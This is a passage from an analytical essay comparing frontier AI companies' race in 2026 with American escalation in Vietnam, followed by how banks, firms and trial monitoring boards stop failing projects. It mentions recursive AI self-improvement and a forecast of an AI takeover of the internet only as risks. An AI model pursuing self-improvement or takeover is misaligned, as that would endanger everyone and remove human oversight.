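Scaling earns $35 billion more than pausing in both cases, so the contract does not increase the financial advantage of scaling. A leader willing to give up $35 billion for safety could pause the first company. But pausing the second would bankrupt it unless it could borrow more or renegotiate. The leader should ignore past spending but can legitimately take the future bill from the contract into account.

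Anthropic's actual position is less tight than this. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover two years of operating expenses at the third quarter's rate. In the first half of the year it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. During a pause, it could use some of the computing power meant for future models to do safety research or serve more customers with existing models. It could therefore afford to wait some months. A pause of several years would be much harder, because Anthropic would have to keep paying its bills and find customers for several times as much computing power.

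Anthropic also chose to sign these contracts. Short-term commitments for computing power cost it significantly more, and the extra money in effect buys the ability to stop. McNaughton warned in 1965 that ground troops would be hard to withdraw once they arrived. A company that thinks it may need to pause has a similar reason to be careful about what it signs.

In June, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who was OpenAI's head of strategic futures by September, described a more immediate pressure. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that companies recover much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window," he wrote. Anthropic's accounts give this some support. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts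 reduced its revenue by about $600 million.

Suppose a model earns most of its profit in the six months before a rival releases something better. If the company delays the model by a week and the rival does not wait, the company loses about 4% of that profit. If both wait a week, the six months start and end a week later. Dean Ball was objecting to government limits on who could buy the newest models, but his argument also shows why a coordinated delay would cost each company much less than a unilateral one.

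### Do the companies support enforceable limits?

If competition were the main obstacle, AI companies should welcome limits that apply to all of them. Some do, but their support depends on the particular law.

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate voted to require independent reviews of the most advanced models at least every 120 days (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Reviewers would assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or caused $1 billion in property damage. They would publish their findings, but the state could not use the findings to halt development.

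Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI preferred Illinois's law, under which auditors check once a year that companies follow their own safety guidelines and make the required disclosures. Google also disagreed with Anthropic, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, replied that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers legislators feared. He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He said different rules in each state would cause confusion without making anyone safer. By early December the two chambers were still negotiating. Mendelsohn (2026) notes in *Massachusetts might become the first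 US state to require independent AI evals* that the House version does not require the reviews and that the bill will die unless both chambers pass it by 5 January.

Profit explains OpenAI's opposition better than competition does. Reviews take time and a late release is expensive, but OpenAI's main American rivals would face the same reviews, and the reviews would not force anyone to stop. Fowler may also be right that delay would leave software less well defended.

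OpenAI has been more receptive in Washington. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September senators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) describes OpenAI as the most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. A power to block models is a much stronger limit than a published review, but the draft would also override state AI laws, freeing OpenAI from rules like the one in Massachusetts.

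Then, in October, Anthropic faced a backlash of its own that put it on the defensive, after someone leaked a federal bill it had been circulating in Congress (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). The bill would have let the government block a model only if it could show a court that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

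Company leaders have also spent heavily on elections. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). According to Fortune (2025), the network launched in 2025 with $100 million and planned to oppose politicians it thought were holding back the AI industry. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a rival group that favours more safety rules.

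The two sides spent against each other in a Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator who accuses technology companies of lobbying against the rules they ask for. Groups that favour AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who promised not to take his cues from either company.

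Five months later Brockman and Altman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Brockman may have changed his mind, or he may prefer that companies rather than legislators design the limits. The donations are better evidence than the proposal of what he wanted at the time, because they cost him money.

Critics told the Associated Press that the companies' warnings help them win public favour and set the terms of their own regulation before they sell shares. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

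Profit could explain both companies' positions after the fact. Anthropic markets itself as the careful company, so strict reviews might hurt it less than its rivals. An explanation this flexible is hard to refute, and the positions could also reflect an honest disagreement about which rules work. The record does show that "we would slow down if everyone had to" does not fully explain what holds the companies back.

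### Ellsberg's rules for an AI company

An AI company has no election to face, but it does have to launch its next model and raise more money. Ellsberg's rules for presidents therefore translate into a hypothesis about AI companies:

| Ellsberg's rules for presidents | Version for AI companies |
|---|---|
| Do not lose South Vietnam before the next election | Do not fall behind before the next model or funding round |
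| Avoid drastic steps unless the first rule requires them | Avoid steps you consider dangerous unless you would otherwise fall behind |
| Do the least that will prevent a loss for the next six months | Take the smallest risk that will keep you level until then |

No leading company has chosen to hold back long enough to lose its place, which fits the first rule. Anthropic did announce, five weeks after filing to sell shares, that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. A company worried above all about its next funding round might not do that. But six weeks may have been too short for Anthropic to lose its position, and investors may have found the caution reassuring.

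The second rule has the best support, because OpenAI pursues recursive self-improvement to stay at the frontier despite Pachocki's fears about it. Mowshowitz finds the same reasoning in Anthropic's filing. In his summary, Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve itself.

The rule also implies that a company takes its biggest risks when it is behind. This is hard to check because the race is so close that both companies can reasonably think they are behind. Some observers thought Anthropic was winning when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter.

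The third rule does not fit Anthropic or OpenAI, which are trying to win. Johnson chose less than his generals said they needed to win, but Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments is more than the minimum needed to keep level for six months, and OpenAI has sought more and more computing power since 2017.

The timing of decisions cannot settle the question either. A president faces an election every four years, but AI companies release models so often that almost any decision comes shortly before a launch.

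The hypothesis mostly restates the competition explanation and adds a deadline. The deadline matters because a company that could survive a quiet year may not survive a bad one just before it needs money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes frontier AI as an "existential" race for market share. It argues that if companies' fear for their own survival is the main distortion, policymakers should first decide whether to protect them from financial distress.

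### Other accounts of the same behaviour

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has also compared AI with Vietnam, but he focuses on doubt that the effort will succeed. In *Could generative AI turn out to be the tech industry’s Vietnam?*, he describes the war as a hugely expensive campaign that was driven by arrogance and continued for years despite evidence that it was not working. He asks whether AI could be a similar mistake, since companies have invested trillions of dollars in systems that are still unreliable and most pilot projects have not paid off.

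If Marcus is right, the classic definition of escalation fits without any argument about safety. But Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which would be unlikely if its customers were getting nothing for their money. The analogy works better as a warning about the future. If demand stopped growing while AI companies still had computing bills to pay, they would have to choose whether to add to their past spending despite the bad news, and investors could see what they chose.

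Doubt about success could even explain some of the calls for restraint. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that the companies may want to slow down because they are spending too fast. This is less convincing because Anthropic is not short of cash.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are concerned with doubt about safety. In an online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they ask why people would build something that might kill them. They see "a grain of truth" in the idea that each person gains by joining a race they cannot stop. Musk, for example, said in 2025 that AI was coming whether he took part or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. But they think other causes matter more:

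- **Familiarity with danger.** Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. AI researchers casually exchange estimates of catastrophe above 10%.
- **Optimism.** People who start ambitious companies tend to overestimate their chances and become attached to an appealing solution.
- **Belief without feeling.** Executives may accept the arguments about extinction without imagining their own friends and children dying.
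- **Selection.** People who expected superintelligence to be lethal did not found AI companies, so the founders are those who had convinced themselves it would be all right.

None of these causes depends on past spending. They would operate even on the day a company was founded, so they are alternatives to escalation of commitment rather than versions of it. Selection is especially useful because it explains why founders persist without assuming that their judgement has become distorted.

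Yudkowsky and Soares knew many of the founders, but they say much of their account is guesswork, and they want AI development to stop. Their idea that executives do not feel their beliefs is the hardest to test. Coxon's report that senior people express fear in private counts somewhat against it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also tells prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That is weaker evidence, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

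They also point out that the founders did not originally give China as their reason for building AI. This suggests that some of today's arguments were added later, as self-justification would predict. But competition was already a reason in 2015, when Altman told Musk that somebody other than Google should build AI first.

### A loss that nobody can leave to a successor

The two cases differ in several ways that affect whether an explanation can carry over from one to the other.

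| | Vietnam in 1965 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main doubt | About success | About safety |
| What leaders expected from the next step | To avoid defeat for a while | A better product and more revenue |
| What would follow if they stopped | The Communists would probably take South Vietnam | Rivals would carry on building AI |
| What the leader gains from success | Authority and reputation | Authority, reputation and great wealth |
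| Who inherits the worst outcome | The next president | Nobody |

The last and largest difference is that an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including the executive and any successor. The blame model depends on there being a successor to inherit the failure. Johnson left the war to Nixon, and Nixon's successor was in office when Saigon fell.

The risk to their own lives gives AI leaders a selfish reason for caution that Johnson lacked, but it may be a weak one, because a leader receives a large share of the gains and bears only one person's share of the danger. Suppose an executive believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone if their company stops, and a 10.5% chance if it continues. Continuing adds half a percentage point to the executive's own risk of death, which some people would accept for a fortune and a place in history. Across eight billion people, the same increase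 amounts to 40 million expected deaths.

Someone who cared only about blame would be even less cautious, since nobody would be left to blame them. Fear of blame should make leaders more cautious about disasters that people survive, such as the internet takeover that Amodei thinks could happen within a year, when he would probably still be running Anthropic. Leaders who expect trouble that soon are unlikely to be able to leave it to a successor, so on this point the blame model predicts more caution from them than from a president near the end of his term.

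## What stopped American escalation in Vietnam?

American escalation in Vietnam stopped twice. In March 1968 Johnson turned down a request for about 206,000 more troops and limited the bombing of the North, but the fighting continued. Nixon, who inherited the war, fought it for four years. In the summer of 1973, after the last American troops had left, Congress cut off the money for further combat and Nixon had to stop bombing Cambodia.

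### The request for 206,000 troops

At the end of January 1968, during the Tet new year holiday, communist forces attacked most of South Vietnam's cities and provincial capitals. They suffered very heavy losses and soon lost nearly everything they had captured. But the attacks began only five days after Westmoreland had reported that the enemy had been driven away from many population centres.

General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, visited Saigon in late February and reported that the attack had nearly succeeded in a dozen places. He requested 206,756 troops above the existing limit of 525,000, according to the Pentagon Papers' *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*. Meeting the request in full would have required calling up about 262,000 reservists, a step Johnson had avoided since 1965.

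Westmoreland later denied asking for 206,000 men, saying the figure was one of several packages discussed in case the situation got worse. Some historians think Wheeler used the crisis to get the reserves called up, because the war had left few troops for emergencies elsewhere. Two weeks before the request, the chiefs had advised against sending Westmoreland reinforcements unless reservists replaced them. McNamara sent about 10,500 men anyway.

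### Clifford's review

Clark Clifford replaced McNamara on 1 March. Johnson had asked him to lead a review of the request. At the review's first meeting, Clifford went beyond the request and asked whether the present course could ever succeed, even with far more than 200,000 extra troops.

In a 1981 interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, Clifford said he spent three days questioning the Joint Chiefs. They didn't know how long the war would take, how many more troops it would need or whether 206,000 would be enough. Their only plan was to wear the North Vietnamese down, and they saw no sign that this was close to working. Clifford said he went in still believing in the policy and came out convinced that the war could not be won within the limits Johnson had set, which Clifford thought were right.

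This is a flattering story told 13 years later, and a tour of Asian allies had already given Clifford doubts. But notes from the time support part of it. On 22 March he told Johnson that the military had no plan for victory, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume VI, Vietnam, January-August 1968*.

The review's written advice was much milder. The memorandum of 4 March recommended sending 22,000 men, calling up reserves and deciding about the rest week by week, and it advised against a new peace initiative. One draft had said there was no reason to believe that another 200,000 troops, or "double or triple that quantity", could drive the enemy out of South Vietnam. The Pentagon historian found that the advice resembled the response to every earlier request, which was to send what was readily available and study the situation.

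The delay mattered more than the memorandum. On 10 March the New York Times revealed the request. Two days later Senator Eugene McCarthy, who opposed the war, came close to beating Johnson in the New Hampshire primary, and on 16 March Robert Kennedy entered the race. Johnson had tentatively approved 30,000 more troops on 13 March, but he abandoned the increase before the end of the month. Meanwhile Clifford was quietly recruiting officials who wanted to change the president's mind, and he recalled that they would ask whether a colleague was "with us".

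### The Wise Men

Johnson also consulted a group of former officials and generals known as the Wise Men. In November 1967 most of them saw reasons for hope. When they met again on 25 March 1968, a general, a CIA analyst and a State Department official briefed them.

The general said the enemy had lost 80,000 dead and had perhaps 240,000 regular soldiers left. Arthur Goldberg, the ambassador to the United Nations, asked how many were usually wounded for each one killed. The general said three, which implied 240,000 wounded and 320,000 casualties in all. "Who the hell is there left for us to be fighting?" Goldberg asked, as Clifford later told it. Philip Habib, the State Department official, was the gloomiest of the three and said military victory was unachievable.

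The next day McGeorge Bundy, who had urged Johnson to bomb the North in 1965, gave him the majority's view that the United States could not achieve its goals in the time it had left and had to start disengaging. Former secretary of state Dean Acheson, George Ball and three others agreed with Bundy, while Generals Omar Bradley and Maxwell Taylor and the diplomat Robert Murphy disagreed.

The Wise Men had no authority over the war, but Johnson could not easily dismiss them as habitual critics, because Ball was the only one of the six who had opposed the war from the start. They also showed him that he might be missing information. Johnson said the picture they described differed from the one he had been getting, and the next day he called in two of the briefers to hear them himself.

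### Why did Johnson change course?

On 31 March Johnson announced that he would stop bombing most of North Vietnam, send 13,500 support troops and not run for re-election. The new limit on American forces was 549,500. Three days later Hanoi agreed to make contact.

On 22 March, Clifford proposed halting the bombing north of the 20th parallel. Secretary of State Dean Rusk drafted a similar proposal three days later, though TIME credited Clifford with persuading Johnson to restrict the bombing. The Pentagon Papers give two main reasons for the new policy: Johnson's civilian advisers no longer believed that more troops would bring victory closer, and Johnson felt a need to reunite the country.

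Johnson's own words suggest that he was also running out of means to escalate. On the morning of 26 March, before the Wise Men gave their verdict, he told his generals that Westmoreland could have the full number of troops if he considered them necessary and "if we could get them". He complained about a growing deficit, a tax bill stuck in Congress and the danger to the dollar. According to Clifford's notes in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Senator Russell opposed calling up the reserves and could move to repeal the Tonkin Gulf Resolution. By then Westmoreland was willing to settle for the 13,500 support troops and some aircraft.

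Johnson had capped the American effort, but he had not decided to leave and probably had not given up on winning. His officials expected Hanoi to reject the offer, and bad weather would have prevented most bombing around Hanoi in April anyway. Hours before the speech, he told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would not pull out. In May, Johnson seemed annoyed when Clifford told him that the war could not be won by military means, according to a passage from Clifford's memoir in the Rolling Thunder Remembered blog post *Mr President You Have No Plan to Win the War*.

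Historians also disagree about why Johnson decided not to run again. He said the turning point had come the previous November, before Tet. His health was poor, and by March he faced a hard fight for the nomination. He had evidently not told all his advisers, because on 22 March Bundy warned that another hard-line speech would cost him the election. Once he was out of the race, he no longer had to fear losing votes by doing less in Vietnam, and his critics could not easily call the peace offer a campaign trick.

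### How Congress used its control of money

Presidents can veto a law that forbids them to fight, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override it. But the Constitution allows the government to spend only what Congress has approved, so a president who wants to continue a war needs majorities in both houses, and either house can stop new funding by doing nothing. Congress can also attach a ban to a spending bill that the president needs for other purposes.

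Congress was slow to use this power. In April 1970 Nixon sent American troops into Cambodia to attack communist bases. Senators John Sherman Cooper and Frank Church proposed cutting off money for the operation. The Senate agreed at the end of June, as the troops were leaving, but the House did not. A weaker version, which became law in January 1971, banned spending on American ground troops or military advisers in Cambodia but allowed bombing. A similar ban covered Laos, so when South Vietnam's army invaded Laos in February, American aircraft supported it but American ground troops did not go in.

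The decisive vote came after the United States and North Vietnam signed a peace agreement in January 1973. Nixon had privately promised South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, to respond with force if the North broke the agreement. He was also still bombing Cambodia, and in June Congress attached a ban on that bombing to a spending bill. Nixon vetoed the bill, and the House failed to override him.

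But the government needed new spending laws to keep operating after its financial year ended on 30 June, and congressional leaders were ready to attach the ban to one bill after another. Nixon, already weakened by the Watergate scandal, accepted a deadline of 15 August. After that date, the government could not spend money on combat in Vietnam, Laos or Cambodia unless Congress approved. The ban is usually called the Case-Church amendment, after Church and Senator Clifford Case. Nixon would have preferred to keep bombing, but it stopped on the deadline.

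Congress also reduced military aid to South Vietnam, from more than $2 billion in the 1973 fiscal year to about $1 billion in 1974 and $700 million in 1975. In April 1975 President Gerald Ford asked for another $722 million, but Congress did not provide it, and Saigon fell at the end of the month. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, blamed Congress for the defeat. Some historians put more weight on corruption and poor leadership in South Vietnam, and doubt that additional aid would have done much more than postpone the defeat.

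Congress was much better at preventing a return to war than at ending one. It kept paying for the war while American troops were fighting, partly because members feared that voters would accuse them of abandoning the troops. In September 1970 the Senate voted 55 to 39 against a deadline for withdrawal. The 1973 ban on combat funding passed after the troops and prisoners were home.

### Why a new president was not enough

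Nixon had not opposed the war or its expansion, but he had not ordered them either. If Croco's research on blame is right, he should have found it easier to withdraw, as a new leader from the other party with no connection to Johnson's decisions. Yet more than a third of the Americans killed in the war, about 21,000, died after the start of 1969.

| Year | Americans killed | US troops in Vietnam at the end of the year |
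|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 11,780 | about 475,000 |
| 1970 | 6,173 | about 335,000 |
| 1971 | 2,414 | about 157,000 |
| 1972 | 759 | about 24,000 |
| 1973 | 68 | about 50 |

Nixon steadily reduced the ground war while expanding the war in other ways. He secretly bombed Cambodia from March 1969, later sent troops there, and mined Haiphong harbour in 1972. The last two were on Ellsberg's list of steps that earlier presidents had avoided.

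Nixon kept Johnson's aim of preserving a non-communist South Vietnam. The day before taking office, he said Lodge could assure the South Vietnamese of his strong support, but that they should understand how critical American public opinion had become, according to *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume VI*. Withdrawing troops gradually while training the South Vietnamese to replace them let him respond to public opinion without giving up that aim.

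Nixon also ordered a review when he took office. It revealed sharp disagreements among officials about how well the war was going, but it did not lead him to abandon the aim. *Secret Viet Study for Nixon Stirs Furor*, a 1972 press report, judged that his later actions had followed the pessimists' assessments, while his public explanations sounded more like the optimists'.

Nixon soon had his own reasons to fear a defeat. In December 1970 his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recorded in his diary that Kissinger opposed withdrawing all combat troops by the end of 1971 because trouble might follow in 1972, when they would have to answer for it in the election. This is unusually direct evidence that Ellsberg's first rule applied in a president's inner circle, though it shows Kissinger's reasoning and not necessarily Nixon's.

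### Why Korea ended sooner

The Korean War seems to show that a new leader can be enough to end a war. Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, and the two sides signed an armistice that July. For the last 15 months of the war, only the treatment of prisoners held up a ceasefire, mainly the question of whether to send captured communist soldiers home against their will. The final agreement was essentially the same as one proposed more than a year earlier.

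Stanley (2009), in *Ending the Korean War*, argues that wars can get stuck when the people in charge cannot or will not respond to bad news. She identifies three obstacles:

- **Preference:** leaders benefit from the war and don't want it to end.
- **Information:** leaders receive poor information or fail to learn from it.
- **Entrapment:** leaders want to stop, but allies or opponents at home prevent them.

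The book *Paths to Peace* argues that these obstacles become more entrenched the longer a war lasts. A change in the governing coalition, the small group that makes foreign policy, can remove them.

In her account, ending the Korean War took a change of leaders on both sides. The Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, benefited from the war and kept China fighting after its leaders were ready to compromise. He died in March 1953, and his successors wanted peace. President Truman could not easily back down over the prisoners of war, whereas his successor, Eisenhower, was a Republican with a reputation for toughness and was openly willing to escalate.

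The political scientist Branislav Slantchev questions whether these changes caused the peace. He argues that if a government comes to power because the old policy has failed, the real cause of the peace may be whatever convinced people of that failure. He also suggests that China may have had its own reasons to keep fighting until Eisenhower threatened to expand the war. Truman's unpopular military build-up may have made that threat possible.

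Both interpretations help explain why Nixon did not repeat Eisenhower's success. Nixon had been Eisenhower's vice president and thought threats had worked in Korea, but similar threats did not move Hanoi. North Vietnam also had no change of leadership like Moscow's. Its president, Ho Chi Minh, died in September 1969, but Le Duan, who already dominated war policy, stayed in charge. The Korean armistice also left a friendly government in Seoul with American troops to protect it, whereas Hanoi wanted the Americans out and the government in Saigon gone.

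Slantchev's objection applies less to Clifford. Johnson had chosen him as a supporter of the war, not as someone who would wind it down, so Clifford's change of mind is better evidence that a newcomer asking basic questions can make a difference.

### Which features recur?

| | Johnson, March 1968 | Nixon, 1969–72 | Congress, 1973 | Korea, 1953 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh decision-maker | Clifford, under the same president | Nixon | No | Eisenhower and Stalin's successors |
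| Review that questioned the aim | Yes, though its written advice was cautious | Reviewed progress but kept the aim | No | Not decisive |
| Outside control of resources | Congress resisted new taxes and a call-up | Limited bans on ground troops | Ban on combat spending | Not decisive |
| Leader released from re-election | Yes | Not until November 1972 | Yes | No |
| Result | Escalation capped | Troops withdrawn, war widened | Combat ended | Armistice |

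The most common factor in stopping escalation was a new decision-maker, but Nixon's record shows that a newcomer who keeps the old aim may also continue the war. Clifford had less power than Nixon but questioned the war more fundamentally. Freedom from seeking re-election was not enough either. Nixon could not run again after 1972, yet he kept bombing Cambodia until Congress stopped him.

Control of money was the only one of the four that stopped a president who wanted to continue. It worked in 1973 because Nixon needed the spending bills by a fixed date and could not get the money elsewhere. In 1968 outside control was less direct, but Johnson still had to consider what Congress would pay for. Earlier increases had been small enough for him to avoid that question, but the size of the 1968 request forced him to face it all at once.

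## Which rules and bodies have stopped projects elsewhere?

A new defence secretary and Congress's control of funding helped stop American escalation in Vietnam. Banks, companies, hospitals and governments have built similar checks into their ordinary procedures. They apply these checks to many projects, so researchers can look for patterns that would not show up in a single war.

### Changing who decides

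When a borrower gets into trouble, a bank first sets money aside for the expected loss (a provision) and later writes off what it can't recover. The executive who approved the loan has reasons to delay both. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that turnover among senior executives predicted provisions and write-offs, but not the other way round. This suggests that the banks weren't simply dismissing executives over losses they had already admitted.

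New executives may also admit losses for a selfish reason, since they can blame their predecessor and make their own later results look better. In *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri studied Indian banks whose chief executives left only because they had reached retirement age, so poor performance could not have caused the change. The new chief executives still increased provisions for bad loans and cut lending. But Sarkar and colleagues found that "ever-greening", or lending more to bad borrowers to hide their difficulties, could not explain the results. New leaders evidently change course, but not always to correct an old escalation.

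*Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures* (Chulkov and Barron, 2021) looked for a similar pattern in 3,061 American firms between 1992 and 2017. It treated a newly reported discontinued operation, a part of the business that the firm was closing or selling, as a sign that the firm had given up on a past investment.

| Why the chief executive left | Departures | Were new discontinued operations more likely in that year's accounts? |
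|---|---|---|
| Illness or death | 127 | No clear difference |
| Planned succession | 2,015 | No clear difference |
| Resigned, retired before 60 or was fired | 1,454 | Yes |

Departures caused by death or illness would be the best test of whether a new leader makes the difference, because they are rarely related to a failing investment. But firms reported new discontinued operations in about 6% of years, so 127 such departures would normally coincide with about seven reports. That is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

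The result for planned successions is more discouraging. Chulkov and Barron point out that successors in planned handovers tend to follow their predecessors and make few major changes, so the old strategy may continue.

Unplanned departures are harder to interpret. A board that discovers a failing investment may fire the chief executive and close the investment at the same time, in which case the new leader did not cause the closure. Chulkov and Barron also suggest that some executives hide a failure and leave before the accounts reveal it, so that the successor inherits the loss, as in the blame model.

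A newcomer may also share the old optimism. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) gave business students and managers a case about a new truck valve that had sold badly for two years. The figures showed that the company would do better to drop the valve and sell the equipment, but 68 of the 130 people in the main analysis chose to keep the product. Responsibility for the launch had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for what people believed about the product's prospects. People who had merely formed a good opinion of the valve at the start also gave the bad news too little weight. A replacement who already believes in a project, as Nixon believed in preserving South Vietnam, may therefore be little more likely to stop it than the person who started it.

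*Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that changing the decision maker and watching lenders more closely both reduced escalation in commercial lending. However, banks relied on lenders' own risk ratings to decide when to intervene. Some lenders resisted giving a borrower a worse rating because it would have led the bank to intervene, and they increased their commitment to those borrowers.

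### Fixing the criterion in advance

A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, under which a project must halt or be reviewed. In theory, people choose it before they have spent much or had a failure to explain away.

In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways to make people respond to bad news. Three worked best: setting minimum targets that would force a change of policy if the project missed them, making failure less threatening, and judging people by how they made the decision instead of by its outcome. Other researchers later tested the third method in two experiments, the second with a stronger version and more participants, and found no effect. In a working organisation, Dunegan and colleagues tested reducing the risk of project failure, a remedy related to making failure less threatening, and found that it did not help either.

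Who sets the target seems to matter. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five decision aids on senior executives deciding whether to continue a failing product. Between 45% and 100% of them continued, depending on the condition. All 20 academic experts who were shown the same financial information chose to stop.

Better information did not help the executives much, and neither did asking them to write their own stopping rule at the launch. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that some ignored the rule they had written. A rule set for them in advance worked better, and bringing in a new decision maker worked slightly better still. None of the five aids removed the bias completely.

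A rule can even encourage people to continue. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave business students a similar case and told some of them that the product needed a market share of at least 25%. After two years, its share was 23.75%. Of the students told about the minimum, 73% continued, compared with 51% of those given no minimum. Among students who had not launched the product themselves, the figures were 69% and 35%, so the rule removed most of the benefit of giving the decision to someone new.

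Liang argues that the minimum became a goal in itself and that a near miss made it look achievable. Students may also have inferred from the rule that the company would be satisfied with 25%. But in a second experiment, the instructions said the company should end the product if its share fell below 10%. The share fell to 9.5%, and 60% of the students with the rule still continued, compared with 43% of those without it. That difference could more easily be due to chance, but most of the students with the rule disobeyed it, which they could do because they were also the ones applying it.

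### Independent monitors with access to the results

In clinical trials, a data monitoring board reviews the results while the trial is still running, applies the stopping rule and can recommend ending the trial. The board is usually a small group of outside doctors and statisticians. The doctors treating the patients normally don't see those results.

Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the board will stop the trial if it sees a difference so large that chance would produce it only 5% of the time. The risk of a false alarm is 5% if the board looks once, 14% if it looks five times at even intervals, and 19% if it looks ten times.

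A stopping boundary corrects for this by requiring a larger difference at each look. With five looks, a significance threshold of about 1.6% at each one brings the overall risk of a false alarm back to 5%. Many boundaries are stricter early on and looser later, because the first results come from few patients.

**The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial.** In the 1980s, American doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. Survivors with these extra beats had about four times the death rate of other survivors, so most doctors assumed that suppressing the beats would save lives, though no trial had shown that it did. The US government's heart institute decided to test three of the drugs on about 4,400 patients.

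The investigators planned to test only whether the drugs were beneficial. DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* recounts that the board met three months before the first patient enrolled and asked for stronger proof of benefit. The board also added a boundary for harm, which it did not expect to need.

In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the two groups labelled Drug X and Drug Y. Three patients in one group had died suddenly and 19 in the other. The members could have asked which group was which, but they had seen only about 5% of the expected deaths, so they decided not to ask and to meet again in six months.

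The centre that handled the data kept checking it every month and warned the institute in late January 1989 that the difference had grown. The board learned on 2 March that the group with more deaths was the one taking the drugs. It asked for a check of the treatment codes and for any deaths the clinics had not yet reported, then met on 16 and 17 April.

| Results | Sudden deaths on the drugs | Sudden deaths on placebo | Chance of so large a difference if the drugs did nothing |
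|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988, as the board saw them | 19 | 3 | about 1 in 1,200 |
| September 1988, with late reports added | 22 | 10 | about 1 in 20 |
| April 1989, for two of the drugs | 33 | 9 | about 1 in 3,700 |

The last column assumes that each death was equally likely to occur in either of two equal groups, and it does not correct for repeated looks at the data. It shows that the board's delay was defensible, because the September figures would have crossed the boundary for harm, but the late reports would then have brought them back inside it. The board would have stopped a major trial on evidence that weakened immediately afterwards.

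By April the evidence was much stronger, and the board recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, when 15% of the expected deaths had occurred. The institute heard the same day, the investigators heard the next day, and drug regulators in the United States, Canada and Sweden heard immediately afterwards. According to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking the two drugs had died from any cause in an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. At those rates, giving the drugs to the same number of patients for another ten months would have caused about 34 more deaths.

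The board let the third drug, moricizine, continue because it worked differently and its early results were slightly favourable. In the original design, every patient had taken a drug during a two-week introductory period, so nobody could tell whether the first doses were dangerous. The board changed the design so that some patients took a placebo for those two weeks. By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly on moricizine during this period and 3 on placebo, and the board ended the trial.

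The doctors had a strong belief, a widespread practice to defend and a measure of success, fewer irregular heartbeats, that kept showing good results. The board avoided being misled because it counted deaths. Nobody had kept investing after a clear failure, so this was not escalation in Staw's sense.

Boards sometimes fail to stop a harmful trial. In late 1999 the board monitoring a large trial of the painkiller Vioxx saw more serious heart problems among patients taking it than among those taking an older painkiller. The board let the trial finish, and Merck, which made Vioxx, did not withdraw it until 2004. Merck had designed the trial to compare damage to the stomach, and the board could not easily tell whether Vioxx was harming the heart or the older drug was protecting it. A stopping boundary is most useful when someone has considered beforehand which harm to measure.

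### Cost limits written into law

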